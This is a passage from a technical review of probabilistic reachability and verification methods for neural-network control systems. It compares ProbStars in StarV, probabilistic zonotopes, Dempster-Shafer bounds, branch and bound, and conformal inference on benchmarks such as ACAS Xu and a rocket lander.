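A gust of wind lasts longer than a tenth of a second, so the noise at neighbouring steps is often correlated. A ProbStar can store this in the off-diagonal entries of its covariance matrix without extra variables. The effect on the result can go either way. If a second disturbance acts on the sign-flipping system, then x₂ = α − w₁ + w₂. With correlation ρ between the two disturbances, the variance of x₂ is

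0.25 + 0.02(1 − ρ).

This is 0.27 for independent noise. A constant push has ρ = 1 and cancels out, leaving 0.25, while a push that reverses at each step has ρ = −1 and gives 0.29.

The product 0.9973³⁰ assumes that the noise terms are independent. However they are correlated, adding up the 30 tail probabilities gives a probability of at least 1 − 30 × 0.0027 = 0.919 that the noise stays within its limits throughout.

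If the noise is not Gaussian, the polytopes stay the same but the integrals change. Uniform noise has no tails, so bounding it discards no probability, but the methods of Genz and Botev no longer apply directly. Villanueva and Houska (2020), in *On stochastic linear systems with zonotopic support sets*, study linear systems with independent uniform noise at each step. They approximate the state's distribution from its cumulants, which are numbers such as the mean and variance that describe its shape. This approximation does not give a guaranteed bound, and the distributions at separate steps do not determine the probability of a temporal formula.

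A verifier could also model the noise as a mixture of several Gaussians and keep its Gaussian integration routine, but two components at each of 30 steps produce 2³⁰ combinations. If the noise distribution is only partly known, the verifier needs bounds that hold for every distribution the noise might have.

### Disturbances with no distribution

Some disturbances, such as the slope of an unfamiliar road, have known limits but no credible distribution. Suppose the sign-flipping system also receives a push v between −0.1 and 0.1, so that x₁ = −α + w + v. The probability of "eventually x ≥ 0.5" then depends on v. The worst push, v = −0.1, requires −α + w to reach 0.6 and gives a probability of 0.278, which is the most that can be guaranteed. The best push, v = 0.1, gives 0.375.

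*Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) points out that unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, often makes the worst-case reachable set trivial, because the noise could carry the state almost anywhere. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) therefore looks for a set that contains the state at a given time with high probability over the noise, for every starting state and every sequence of bounded inputs.

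In that definition, the bounded input depends only on time and cannot react to the noise, which matters for some formulas. For the condition that x₁ is at least 0.5 away from zero, on either side, the lowest probability is 0.327 if v is fixed in advance, reached at v = 0. If v can react to α and w, it can always push x₁ towards zero, and the lowest probability falls to 0.239. An input that cannot react could represent the slope of a road, but another driver might react to the car. *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube* (2018) also considers a worst-case bounded disturbance, but asks whether some feedback controller can keep the system within a sequence of target sets despite it, whereas a trained network is a controller that has already been chosen.

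A star can represent v as a predicate variable without a distribution. If v can depend on α and w, a pair (α, w) counts as a failure when at least one allowed v violates the formula. The verifier can find all such pairs by projecting each violating polytope onto the random variables, which removes v, and then integrate over the result to get the probability of failure. Because the same α and w may lead to different branches for different v, the projected polytopes can overlap, and adding their probabilities gives only an upper bound.

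### Which disturbances StarV supports

The closed-loop analysis that Tran and colleagues describe handles only random initial states, although they motivate probabilistic verification partly by uncertainty in sensing and actuating, which often means new noise at every step. StarV's feature list doesn't include noise on the plant, sensors or actuators, and the user supplies one input set and a number of steps. Tran also writes the cruise-control probabilities as conditional only on the initial set X₀.

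An engineer could still represent noise by storing the whole noise sequence in the initial state. For one noise variable over three steps, the enlarged state is (x, p, q, r), where p, q and r are the three disturbances in order. At each step, the plant applies

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Ep, p⁺ = q, q⁺ = r, r⁺ = 0.

The controller reads only x. The enlarged plant is linear and deterministic, with all its randomness in the initial state, so it belongs to the class of systems that StarV analyses. For the cruise controller with one noise variable over 50 steps, the state would grow from six variables to 56. The algorithm would not need to change, but the 54 predicate variables and the extra branches would remain. Neither Tran's slides nor the tool paper reports such an experiment.

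### Probabilistic zonotopes

*Safety Assessment for Stochastic Linear Systems using Enclosing Hulls* (Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, 2009) uses probabilistic zonotopes, an older representation of noisy reachable sets that avoids the growth in variables. A probabilistic zonotope is a Gaussian whose mean can lie anywhere in an ordinary zonotope. The zonotope accounts for bounded inputs with no distribution, and a covariance matrix Σ accounts for the random part.

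A linear map L changes the covariance Σ to LΣLᵀ, and adding independent noise adds the noise's covariance. In the sign-flipping system, with fresh noise at every step, the variance is 0.25 at step 0, 0.26 at step 1 and 0.75 at step 50. The variance is still a single number at step 50, whereas a ProbStar trace would have 51 predicate variables. Althoff and colleagues computed 500 time intervals for randomly generated systems in 0.72 seconds with five state variables and in 29.1 seconds with 100.

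Their method covers continuous time. For every point in the state space, it finds an upper bound on the probability density that any allowed input can produce at any instant of a time interval. Integrating this bound over the unsafe set gives an upper bound on the probability of being there. The method ignores the shape of the distribution outside a confidence set, which extends γ standard deviations along each random generator, and counts all the probability outside as unsafe. The amount it adds is

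1 − erf(γ/√2)²ⁿ,

where n is the number of state variables and erf(γ/√2) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within γ of zero. For γ = 3 and five state variables, the addition is about 0.027. Unlike the loss from cutting off the noise at each step, it doesn't grow with the length of the run.

The method can also handle non-Gaussian noise by enclosing it under a larger Gaussian-shaped bound. If the real starting states and noise are bounded and lie inside the confidence sets, the extra term disappears. The bound on the probability of failure can then be zero, which proves the system is safe.

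The integral bounds the probability that the system is inside the unsafe set at any one instant. Althoff and colleagues describe it as a bound on the probability of hitting the set during an interval, but that probability can be much larger. If the unsafe set is a thin strip across the system's path, nearly every trajectory may cross it during the interval, even though few are inside it at the same moment. A requirement never to enter the strip applies to whole trajectories, so the integral alone does not verify it.

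For the same reason, probabilistic zonotopes cannot in general give the probability of a temporal formula. A system that keeps its state instead of flipping its sign, with the same noise, has x₁ = α + w. Its probabilistic zonotopes are the same as those of the sign-flipping system, but its probability of "eventually x ≥ 0.5" is 0.180 instead of 0.322.

ReLU controllers add another difficulty, because splitting a Gaussian at a neuron's boundary leaves two pieces that are no longer Gaussian. A ProbStar can describe these pieces exactly, but a mean and a covariance matrix cannot. Althoff and colleagues suggest using mixtures of Gaussians to extend their method to nonlinear and hybrid systems. The more recent *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (Modares, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still concerns linear systems, but uses data instead of requiring a precisely known disturbance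 model.

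## When are the computed probabilities sound bounds?

The enclosing hulls of Althoff and colleagues give an upper bound on a probability. StarV's exact mode gives an estimate with six significant figures, and the true probability can be above or below it. If a regulator requires a failure probability below 10⁻⁵, an upper bound below 10⁻⁵ shows that the system meets the requirement. An estimate below 10⁻⁵ shows this only if the verifier can also prove a limit on the estimate's error.

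A bound is sound if the true probability can never lie on the wrong side of it. A verifier could turn ProbStar results into sound bounds, but StarV's published numbers are estimates, and some of them are inconsistent with each other. Two other kinds of method are designed to return sound bounds, but in published tests on the same kinds of network, their intervals are too wide to confirm the probability of a rare failure.

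### Estimates and bounds

StarV's exact mode first finds the polytopes of α values that lead to a violation, then integrates the Gaussian over each one. The first step, set propagation, is exact apart from rounding and the solver's tolerances. If every polytope is empty, the probability of a violation inside the input set is zero, and no integration is needed. Otherwise, the result depends on numerical integration.

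The total is not a sound bound just because each integral has an error bar. On one ACAS Xu network, StarV found 80,621 unsafe output sets. If each had a 95 percent confidence interval, about 4,000 of the intervals would miss the true value. All of them would hold at once with 95 percent confidence if each failed with probability at most 0.05/80,621, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷. With Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about four times as many draws per set, and there is still up to a 5 percent chance that some interval is wrong. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, call such methods "probably sound" and reserve "sound" for methods whose proofs are always valid.

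One way to get a sound bound on a Gaussian integral is to cover the polytope with boxes. In independent standard normal variables, the probability of a box is a product of interval probabilities. Boxes that lie entirely inside the polytope give a lower bound, and adding the boxes that cross its boundary gives an upper bound. For example, the branch where z₁ and z₂ lie between −1 and 1 and z₁ + z₂ ≥ 0 has probability 0.2330. Dividing the square into smaller squares gives these bounds:

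| Side of each square | Number of squares | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.1165 | 0.3495 |
| 1/2 | 16 | 0.1739 | 0.2921 |
| 1/4 | 64 | 0.2034 | 0.2627 |

Halving the side of each square halves the gap and doubles the number of squares on the boundary. With five variables, as in ACAS Xu, it multiplies the number of boundary boxes by about 16, so tight bounds take far more computation.

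Botev's upper bound on a Gaussian integral doesn't require boxes. ProbStars usually have too many inequalities for it, but a verifier can drop some. This enlarges the polytope, so an upper bound on the integral over the larger polytope also holds for the original.

Even these bounds are guaranteed only if the arithmetic is reliable. Computers round most results, so a strict verifier has to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every step. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations do not account for rounding errors, although they say their method could be extended to do so.

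### Bounds when the ReLU is only approximate

The triangle relaxation represents the output of each uncertain neuron with a new variable, β. This variable has a bounded range but no distribution, so the probability of a polytope in α and β together is undefined.

Choosing a distribution for β would distort the computed probabilities. In the sign-flipping system, the triangle allows the first neuron's output to lie between max(0, α) and (α + 1)/2, a range of width (1 − |α|)/2. Suppose a verifier gave β a Gaussian distribution and restricted α and β jointly to the values the triangle allows. This would give almost no weight to starting states near −1 and 1, where the range shrinks to a point, and too much weight to states near zero.

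It is possible to bound the probability of a formula φ without a distribution for β. For each α, let B(α) be the set of β values that the triangles allow, where β now stands for the outputs of all the uncertain neurons. The real network produces one of these values. Therefore:

- if φ holds for every β in B(α), it holds on the real trajectory from α
- if φ holds on the real trajectory from α, it holds for at least one β in B(α).

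Taking probabilities over α alone gives

Pr(φ holds for all β in B(α)) ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ Pr(φ holds for some β in B(α)).

To compute the upper bound, the verifier finds the polytopes in (α, β) where φ holds and projects them onto α. For the lower bound, it does the same with ¬φ. The projected polytopes contain every α for which some β violates the formula, and the verifier subtracts their probability from the input probability. It uses ¬φ because different values of β may satisfy the formula at different steps. Projected polytopes may overlap, but adding up their probabilities can only raise the upper bound and reduce the lower bound, so both remain sound.

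For "eventually within steps 0 to 1, x ≥ 0.5", the triangles allow any x₁ from −1 + 2·max(0, −α) to 1 − 2·max(0, α). The formula therefore holds for all β if α ≥ 0.5 or α ≤ −0.75, and for some β if α ≥ 0.5 or α ≤ 0.25. With the same Gaussian as before (mean 0, standard deviation 0.5, limits −1 and 1), the raw probability is between 0.1800 and 0.8046, and the exact value is 0.2718.

These bounds are wide, but splitting the starting set can tighten them. If the verifier splits it at −0.4 and 0.4, both neurons have fixed signs on the two outer pieces, so the analysis is exact there. On the middle piece, the triangles are still loose, but they allow no state above 0.4, so the formula fails whatever β is. Both bounds are then 0.2718. An approximate analysis can give an exact probability if its errors never affect whether the formula holds.

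The projection can take a lot of computation when many neurons are uncertain. A simpler option is to replace each β with a linear function of α that bounds it from above or below, whichever keeps the final bound valid. In the example, β₁ ≤ (α + 1)/2 and β₂ ≥ −α give x₁ ≥ −1 − 2α, which is at least 0.5 whenever α ≤ −0.75, the same condition that the projection gave. StarV uses neither method to compute probabilities.

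### The ACAS Xu results

Tran and colleagues ran 90 queries on ACAS Xu networks that violate at least one of three safety properties. Each query took between five seconds and two hours on 16 processor cores, and together they took about 24 hours. The system scores five possible advisories and gives the one with the lowest score. A network violates property 2 if "clear of conflict" has the highest score, and properties 3 and 4 if "clear of conflict" has the lowest.

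Their paper prints the results for three networks. The filtered runs drop branches with probabilities below 10⁻⁵.

| Property and network | Mode | Output sets | Raw violation probability | Maximum | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, network 1-6 | Exact | 376,352 | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0134 | 1,287 s |
| 2, network 1-6 | Filtered | 4,874 | 3.88 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0538 | 0.0673 | 228 s |
| 3, network 1-7 | Exact | 500 | 0.986574 | 1 | 7.5 s |
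| 3, network 1-7 | Filtered | 190 | 0.984972 to 0.985307 | 0.998733 | 6.6 s |
| 4, network 1-9 | Exact | 471 | 0.989244 | 1 | 7.2 s |
| 4, network 1-9 | Filtered | 142 | 0.989244 | 1 | 5.4 s |

The maximum also includes the probability of starting outside the input set, which is 1 − 0.9973⁵ = 0.0134 for properties 2 and 3. For property 4, the probability of starting inside the set is 0.989244, which is 0.9973⁴, so only four of the five inputs seem to vary.

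Property 2 applies only to encounters in a certain range of distances and speeds, so an input outside this range cannot violate it. The maximum is therefore relevant to how often the "clear of conflict" score is the highest across all inputs the Gaussian can produce, but it gives little information about how often the network violates property 2 as written.

Filtering saved the most time on network 1-6, where the exact run took almost six times as long as the filtered one. But the filtered upper bound there is nearly 6,000 times the exact value, because the probabilities of the dropped branches total about 0.054. On network 1-9, dropping two thirds of the sets left the result unchanged to six digits.

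If the exact result for network 1-7 is right, the filtered result cannot be a sound bound, because its upper bound of 0.985307 is below the exact value of 0.986574. The gap between the filtered bounds implies that the dropped branches have a total probability of 0.000335, but that total must be at least 0.0016 if the exact result is right.

The first ProbStar study, from 2023, has the same problem. Its results appear alongside those of a competing method in Goubault and Putot's conference slides, *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (2024). For property 3 on network 1-7, the exact mode gave 0.976871, which is below the filtered range of 0.9801 to 0.9804. For property 4 on network 1-9, it gave 0.989244, which is above the filtered range of 0.9796 to 0.98.

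Goubault and Putot's method gives both a lower and an upper bound of 1 for these two cases, so every input in the set violates the property and the raw probability should equal the input probability. StarV's exact results from 2025 agree on both networks, but the 2023 value for network 1-7 is too low by almost 0.01. That error would not matter much for a property that always fails, but it is a thousand times larger than the probability StarV reports for network 1-6.

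### Conflicting results for network 1-6

For property 2 on network 1-6, random sampling found about four violations in ten million samples, while StarV's exact result implies about 92. The 2023 study gives a value about twice as high as the 2025 one for the same query.

| Calculation | Violation probability |
|---|---|
| Exact ProbStars, 2023 | 1.87 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Exact ProbStars, 2025 | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ |
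| Filtered ProbStars, 2023 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0528 |
| Filtered ProbStars, 2025 | 3.88 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0538 |
| Random sampling, 2025 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Goubault and Putot, 2024 | 0 to 0.0200 |

The sampling results conflict with the filtered lower bounds. The 2025 lower bound implies about 39 violations in ten million samples, but only four were observed. Four violations give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ for the probability, and both filtered lower bounds are above this interval. Goubault and Putot's interval contains all the other estimates, so it cannot be used to tell which is right.

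Tran and colleagues do not explain why the sampling result differs from the exact result. Neither their paper nor Goubault and Putot's slides explain why the exact result changed between 2023 and 2025. Until someone resolves this, the probability for this query is uncertain by a factor of more than 40.

Testing the two parts of the calculation separately could locate the error. One could check set propagation by running the network on points from the 80,621 unsafe polytopes, since every point should produce a violation. One could check integration by computing sound bounds on the probabilities of the largest polytopes. One would also need to confirm that the sampling uses the same Gaussian and input limits as the calculation.

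Estimating the probability of rare violations takes many samples, but a program can process the samples in batches and keep only a count of the violations, so it need not run out of memory, as Tran and colleagues argue it might. On network 1-6, ten million samples took 223 seconds, about a sixth as long as the exact run. If the true probability were 9 × 10⁻⁶, that many samples would be enough to estimate it to within about ten percent. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, the same accuracy would take about 26 days of sampling at that speed, so an exact method would be much more useful, provided its integrals were reliable.

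### Dempster-Shafer structures and imprecise distributions

A ProbStar requires a Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, but an engineer may know only that a sensor's average error lies between two values. Goubault and Putot represent such partial knowledge with a probability box, or p-box. A p-box sets a lower and an upper limit on Pr(X ≤ x) for every x and includes every distribution that stays between them. It can describe a Gaussian with an uncertain mean or variance, a uniform distribution with uncertain endpoints, or a quantity for which only the range is known.

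To compute with a p-box, they convert it into a Dempster-Shafer structure, a list of intervals with weights that add up to 1. Each weight is the probability assigned to an interval, but how that probability is spread within the interval is unknown. For any set S,

total weight of intervals inside S ≤ Pr(X in S) ≤ total weight of intervals that touch S.

In one of their examples, the interval [−1, 0.25] has weight 0.1, [−0.5, 0.5] has weight 0.2 and [0.25, 1] has weight 0.3, and the remaining intervals start at 0.5 or higher. Only the first interval lies entirely below 0.4, but the first three all contain values below it. The probability that X ≤ 0.4 is therefore between 0.1 and 0.6. As with β, the lower bound includes an interval's weight only if all its values satisfy the condition, and the upper bound includes it if any value does.

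Sending these intervals through the network one neuron at a time loses the dependence between neurons that share inputs. Goubault and Putot show this with a small network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ are uniform on [−2, 2] and [−1, 1]. Its hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the output is their sum. This output is at least 2 exactly when x₁ ≥ 1, which has probability 0.25. With 1,000 intervals per input, the interval method bounds this probability between 0.062 and 0.502. Using more intervals hardly helps, because the method still loses the dependence between the two neurons.

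Their main method uses zonotopes instead, which preserve much of this link.

1. Divide the range of each input into intervals and find the weight of each.
2. Combine the intervals into boxes. The inputs must be independent, so the weight of a box is the product of its intervals' weights.
3. Send each box through the network as a zonotope, using an over-approximation for every uncertain ReLU.
4. Add up the weights of the boxes whose outputs all satisfy the property to get the lower bound, and of those with any output that might satisfy it to get the upper bound.

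On the small network, this gives a range of 0.25 to 0.251 in three seconds.

Goubault and Putot say that their method, unlike ProbStars, allows arbitrary input distributions instead of only Gaussians and gives "fully guaranteed probability bounds". The drawback is that the number of boxes is the product of the numbers of intervals for each input. For property 2 of ACAS Xu, they used 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals for the five inputs, which makes 600,000 boxes.

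A p-box can also be much less precise than the knowledge it represents. Suppose α in the sign-flipping system is Gaussian with no limits on its values, a standard deviation of 0.5, and a mean somewhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The probability of "eventually x ≥ 0.5" is then between 0.317 and 0.327. The p-box gives a wider range, 0.230 to 0.424, because it also includes distributions that combine tails from Gaussians with different means, such as the upper tail for mean 0.1 and the lower tail for mean −0.1. If α really has one fixed mean, treating that mean as a separate variable would give tighter bounds.

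### Comparison on ACAS Xu and the rocket lander

Goubault and Putot compared their method with the 2023 ProbStar results on ACAS Xu and on two networks that control a rocket landing. The rocket networks have nine inputs, five hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons and three outputs. The first rocket property requires the controller to stop the rocket from tilting to the right when its angle is between −20° and −6° and its rotation and previous commands meet certain conditions. The second is similar.

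| Test | Dempster-Shafer zonotopes | Filtered ProbStars | Exact ProbStars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu property 2, network 2-2 | 0.0042 to 0.0809, 48 s | 0.0195 to 0.0940, 299 s | 0.0354, 2,103 s |
| ACAS Xu property 2, network 2-9 | 0 to 0.0775, 51 s | 0.0003 to 0.107, 505 s | 0.0010, 4,561 s |
| ACAS Xu property 2, network 3-1 | 0.0165 to 0.0879, 44 s | 0.0305 to 0.0726, 203 s | 0.0445, 1,086 s |
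| Rocket property 1, network 0 | 0 to 0.0339, 78 s | 4.15 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.0675, 1,159 s | 7.98 × 10⁻⁸, 5,904 s |
| Rocket property 2, network 0 | 0 to 0.0135, 84 s | 0 to 0.1053, 2,216 s | 0, 13,133 s |
| Rocket property 1, network 1 | 0 to 0.0199, 81 s | 0 to 0.0536, 1,230 s | 8.68 × 10⁻⁸, 5,164 s |
| Rocket property 2, network 1 | 0 to 0.0006, 69 s | 0 to 0.0162, 449 s | 0, 1,496 s |

The Dempster-Shafer method was faster than filtered ProbStars in every test. Its intervals were narrower in all four rocket tests but in only three of the nine ACAS Xu tests for property 2. The time difference is probably larger than the table shows, because the ProbStar times come from runs on up to eight cores of a slightly faster computer. Some of these runs took seven to ten times as long when Goubault and Putot repeated them on one core.

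Neither method's upper bound is much use for the rare rocket failures. On network 0, the Dempster-Shafer upper bound for property 1 is about 400,000 times the exact ProbStar estimate. Either bound guarantees only that the controller fails in at most a few percent of cases.

The exact method reports zero for property 2 on both rocket networks. If this means that no output set touches the unsafe region, it proves that no input in the set violates the property, and the proof does not depend on numerical integration. The other methods could not prove this because their upper bounds are above zero. But a printed zero could be a tiny probability rounded down, so a tool should also report the number of unsafe sets.

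### Branch and bound

Goubault and Putot choose most of their intervals before the analysis starts. Branch and bound instead divides the input space during the analysis, where it helps most. The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues starts with a single box containing all inputs, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. It then repeats these steps:

1. Select the undecided boxes with the highest probabilities.
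2. Bound the network's output on each box with CROWN.
3. If every input in a box satisfies the property, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If every input violates it, subtract the probability from the upper bound.
4. Split the remaining boxes along one input.

The true probability lies between the two bounds after every round, so a user can stop at any time. The bounds converge to the true value if the inputs exactly on the boundary between satisfying and violating the property have probability zero. This condition can fail if a ReLU network is constant over a region and its value there is exactly on the boundary.

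The method can start from an unbounded box instead of cutting off a Gaussian at three standard deviations. It splits off the tails, which remain undecided until their probability becomes negligible. If the inputs are correlated, the algorithm adds a linear layer in front of the network to produce them from independent Gaussian variables. The boxes are then defined over these independent variables, so their probabilities are still easy to compute.

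Boetius and colleagues tested property 2 on three other ACAS Xu networks, with uniform inputs, on a desktop computer without a graphics card. The reference values came from an earlier exact method by Marzari and colleagues.

| Network | Bounds after 10 s | After 1 min | After 1 h | Exact value and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43%, 8 h 46 min |
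| 4-9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15%, 12 h 21 min |
| 5-8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20%, 4 h 35 min |

After ten seconds, the sound upper bounds for networks 4-3 and 5-8 were lower than those of a sampling-based method that took about a minute and guarantees its result with 99.9 percent confidence. These results are not directly comparable with StarV's because the input distribution and the networks differ, but they show how quickly the bounds narrow. After an hour, the smallest gap between the bounds was 0.2 percentage points, more than 200 times the probability StarV reports for network 1-6.

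ProbStars split on neurons, which gives exact sets but integrals that are hard to compute. Branch and bound splits on inputs instead, so the integrals are easy, but it produces many small boxes. Boetius and colleagues suggest splitting on neurons to speed up their branch and bound method, and identify the resulting integrals as the main obstacle.

Li and colleagues, who choose their boxes by sampling near the boundary, also check them with CROWN and report speed-ups of up to ten times over basic branch and bound. They criticize ProbStars for working only on ReLU networks. The probabilistic mode of StarV's 2025 version already handled other piecewise linear activation functions, but not smooth ones such as tanh, which CROWN can bound. Li and colleagues replace the unbounded input space with a large box that contains, for example, more than 99.999 percent of the probability. For a violation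 probability near 10⁻⁵, the box would have to be larger, because the probability left outside it could be as large as the violation probability itself.

Branch and bound could also give sound bounds for temporal formulas. The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues accepts conditions built from linear functions, minima and maxima, which are enough to express the robustness of a bounded STL formula with linear predicates. If the closed loop is unrolled into one network, the algorithm can add a box's probability to the lower bound when the robustness is at least zero everywhere in the box, and subtract it from the upper bound when the robustness is negative everywhere in the box. Boetius and colleagues did not test closed loops, where the linear bounds would become looser with each time step.

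The number of random variables also limits branch and bound. The cruise controller with braking noise over 50 steps has 54 random variables, and halving each variable's range once would produce 2⁵⁴ boxes, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. Branch and bound could therefore succeed only if most of the noise variables hardly affected the result and never needed splitting.

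## What do sampling-based guarantees add when exact propagation is too costly?

With braking noise over 50 steps, the cruise controller has 54 random variables, which is usually too many for exact branches or boxes. An engineer can instead sample independent simulated runs. If 4,603 runs all satisfy a formula, the engineer can claim with 99 percent confidence that at least 99.9 percent of new runs from the same distribution will satisfy it too. The number of runs needed for this claim does not depend on the number of random variables, the size of the network or the length of each run.

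Conformal inference extends this kind of claim from pass-or-fail results to numbers and sets. NNV3 uses it for networks that are too large for star propagation, and Hashemi and various colleagues have combined it with star sets to analyse noisy systems whose equations are unknown. The guarantee is weaker than a proof because it allows a small fraction of runs to behave differently and applies only to the distribution that produced the sample.

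### Scores, ranks and confidence

Conformal inference gives each run a score R that is larger the worse the run fits a prediction or a requirement. If a model predicts a car's speed, the score could be the size of the prediction error. The engineer collects m independent runs, called the calibration sample, sorts their scores so that R₁ < R₂ < … < R_m, and uses the score at a chosen rank ℓ as a threshold. A new run is covered if its score is at most R_ℓ.

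VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of NNV's documentation, gives the guarantee on two levels:

Pr[ Pr(R_new ≤ R_ℓ) > 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is the coverage, the chance that a new run is covered once the calibration sample is fixed. The outer probability is the confidence, which allows for an unlucky calibration sample. The value of δ is the Beta(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ) distribution function evaluated at 1 − ε.

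This formula comes from counting. Let q be the score that a run exceeds with probability ε. The threshold R_ℓ is too low only if it falls below q, which requires at most m − ℓ of the m calibration scores to exceed q. The number that exceed q follows a binomial distribution, so

δ = Σᵢ (m choose i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(m−i), for i = 0, …, m − ℓ.

With ℓ = m, the threshold is the largest score in the sample and only the term (1 − ε)^m remains. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, m must satisfy 0.999^m ≤ 0.01, so m is at least ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 = 4,602.9, or 4,603 runs. Choosing ℓ = m − 1 prevents a single extreme run from setting the threshold, but takes more runs:

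| Coverage | Confidence | Runs needed, ℓ = m | Runs needed, ℓ = m − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 459 | 662 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 4,603 | 6,636 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 6,905 | 9,230 |

Many papers give only a one-level guarantee, which averages over calibration samples. It uses ℓ = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, so 999 runs are enough for 99.9 percent coverage. But about 37 percent of calibration samples of that size produce a threshold that covers less than 99.9 percent of new runs. A safety argument that relies on one particular threshold therefore needs the two-level version.

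Neither version assumes that the scores follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution, but the runs must be independent and come from the same distribution as the new run.

### NNV3's probabilistic mode

A network's output usually has many components, so NNV3 needs a score that covers all of them at once. The basic choice is

R = maxₖ |yₖ − cₖ| / τₖ,

where yₖ is the k-th output, and a separate training sample supplies its average cₖ and a scale τₖ. If R ≤ R_ℓ, every output lies within τₖR_ℓ of its average. The threshold therefore defines a box that contains the whole output vector of a new input with the stated coverage and confidence.

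A box is often much larger than the true set of outputs, because it ignores the relationships between them. NNV3 reduces this error with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network:

1. Draw inputs from the input set and train a small linear or ReLU surrogate on the network's outputs.
2. Compute the surrogate's reachable set as a star.
3. Draw a new calibration sample, and find a box that covers the difference between the network and the surrogate.
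4. Add the box to the star.

If the surrogate's star is ⟨c, V, P⟩ and the error box has centre b and half-widths rₖ, the enlarged set consists of the points

c + b + Vα + β, where α satisfies P and |βₖ| ≤ rₖ.

Adding the error box to the surrogate's star gives another star, with one extra predicate variable βₖ for each output, so the usual linear programs can check whether it touches an unsafe region. An inaccurate surrogate doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because larger errors only widen the box.

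Tumlin and colleagues tested this mode on TinyYOLO, an object detector, with three properties drawn at random from a benchmark of 72. Each calibration used 9,230 samples for coverage and confidence of 99.9 percent. They do not report the rank, but 9,230 is the smallest sample size that achieves these levels with ℓ = m − 1. NNV3 verified each property in 111 to 132 seconds, meaning that the enlarged star did not touch the unsafe region. The star may omit the outputs of some inputs, so the guarantee is that, with 99.9 percent confidence, at most 0.1 percent of inputs from the sampling distribution violate the property. If the star does touch the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive unless NNV3's random search finds an input that violates the property.

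Surrogates become hard to train and analyse when a network has millions of outputs. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that label every pixel of an image. ReLU surrogates had failed on large perturbations because NNV ran out of time or memory. The paper replaces them with a "clipping block", which runs the original network and moves each output to the nearest point in the convex hull of earlier outputs. Because the hull contains all of this new surrogate's outputs, no reachability analysis is needed. The conformal step then bounds how far the block must move a new output.

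On 720 by 960 pixel street images with 12 possible labels, where the network has 8.3 million outputs, the method took 18 minutes on average. It used 8,000 calibration samples with ℓ = 7,999, which gives 99.9 percent coverage with 99.7 percent confidence. The hull is also a star, with the earlier outputs as generators and non-negative predicate variables that sum to 1. Because these variables are only weights, the method cannot trace an unsafe output back to the input that produced it.

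The probabilistic mode's stated coverage may not apply inside a control loop if an analyst calibrates the controller on inputs spread evenly over the reachable set at each step. The real loop may concentrate its states in one corner of that set, where the surrogate is poor. Treating each complete run as one sample avoids this problem. Separate runs are independent, even though the states within a run depend on each other.

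### Surrogates for whole trajectories

*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference* (Hashemi, Qin and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to systems for which only recorded trajectories were available, not equations. The surrogate predicts the next K states from the starting state. Adding the error bound to the surrogate's reachable set gives a flowpipe, a set that contains a new trajectory with a chosen probability. Random disturbances need no separate predicate variables because their effects appear in the surrogate's prediction errors.

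The original method bounded the error of each state variable at each step separately, then added up the probabilities of exceeding these bounds. For a system with 12 state variables and 100 steps, each bound gets only 1/1,200 of the permitted failure probability. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, calculate that 99.99 percent coverage would require at least 24 million calibration runs this way. They instead use the largest scaled error anywhere in the trajectory as a single score, which reduces the minimum to about 10,000 runs.

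This score depends on the worst error, so a surrogate that predicts most runs well and a few badly produces a large flowpipe. Training on the mean squared error can produce such a surrogate. The 2024 method therefore adds a trainable number q and minimises a loss that makes q approximate the score's required quantile while keeping the resulting error bounds small.

Hashemi and colleagues' main test used a quadcopter with a neural network controller and Gaussian noise, over 100 steps of 0.05 seconds. The surrogate had hidden layers of 200 and 400 neurons and took about two hours to train on 40,000 trajectories. They divided the starting set into 64 parts and used the triangle relaxation, which took 160 seconds. All 10,000 new trajectories stayed inside the flowpipe.

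The calibration used 20,000 runs, but the stated coverage of 99.99 percent is a one-level guarantee. Even if the threshold is the largest score in the sample, the two-level formula gives only 86 percent confidence that coverage exceeds 99.99 percent. Reaching 99 percent confidence would take 46,050 runs.

In *PCA-DDReach*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025) made two changes to reduce the size of the flowpipe. They trained a separate small network for each segment of the trajectory, with the starting state as its input, which made exact star analysis practical for the quadcopter. They also used principal component analysis to rotate the error box to follow the directions in which the errors vary, and centred it on the average error. If two errors have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.9, the rotated box has 44 percent of the area of an unrotated box that extends the same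 number of standard deviations in each direction.

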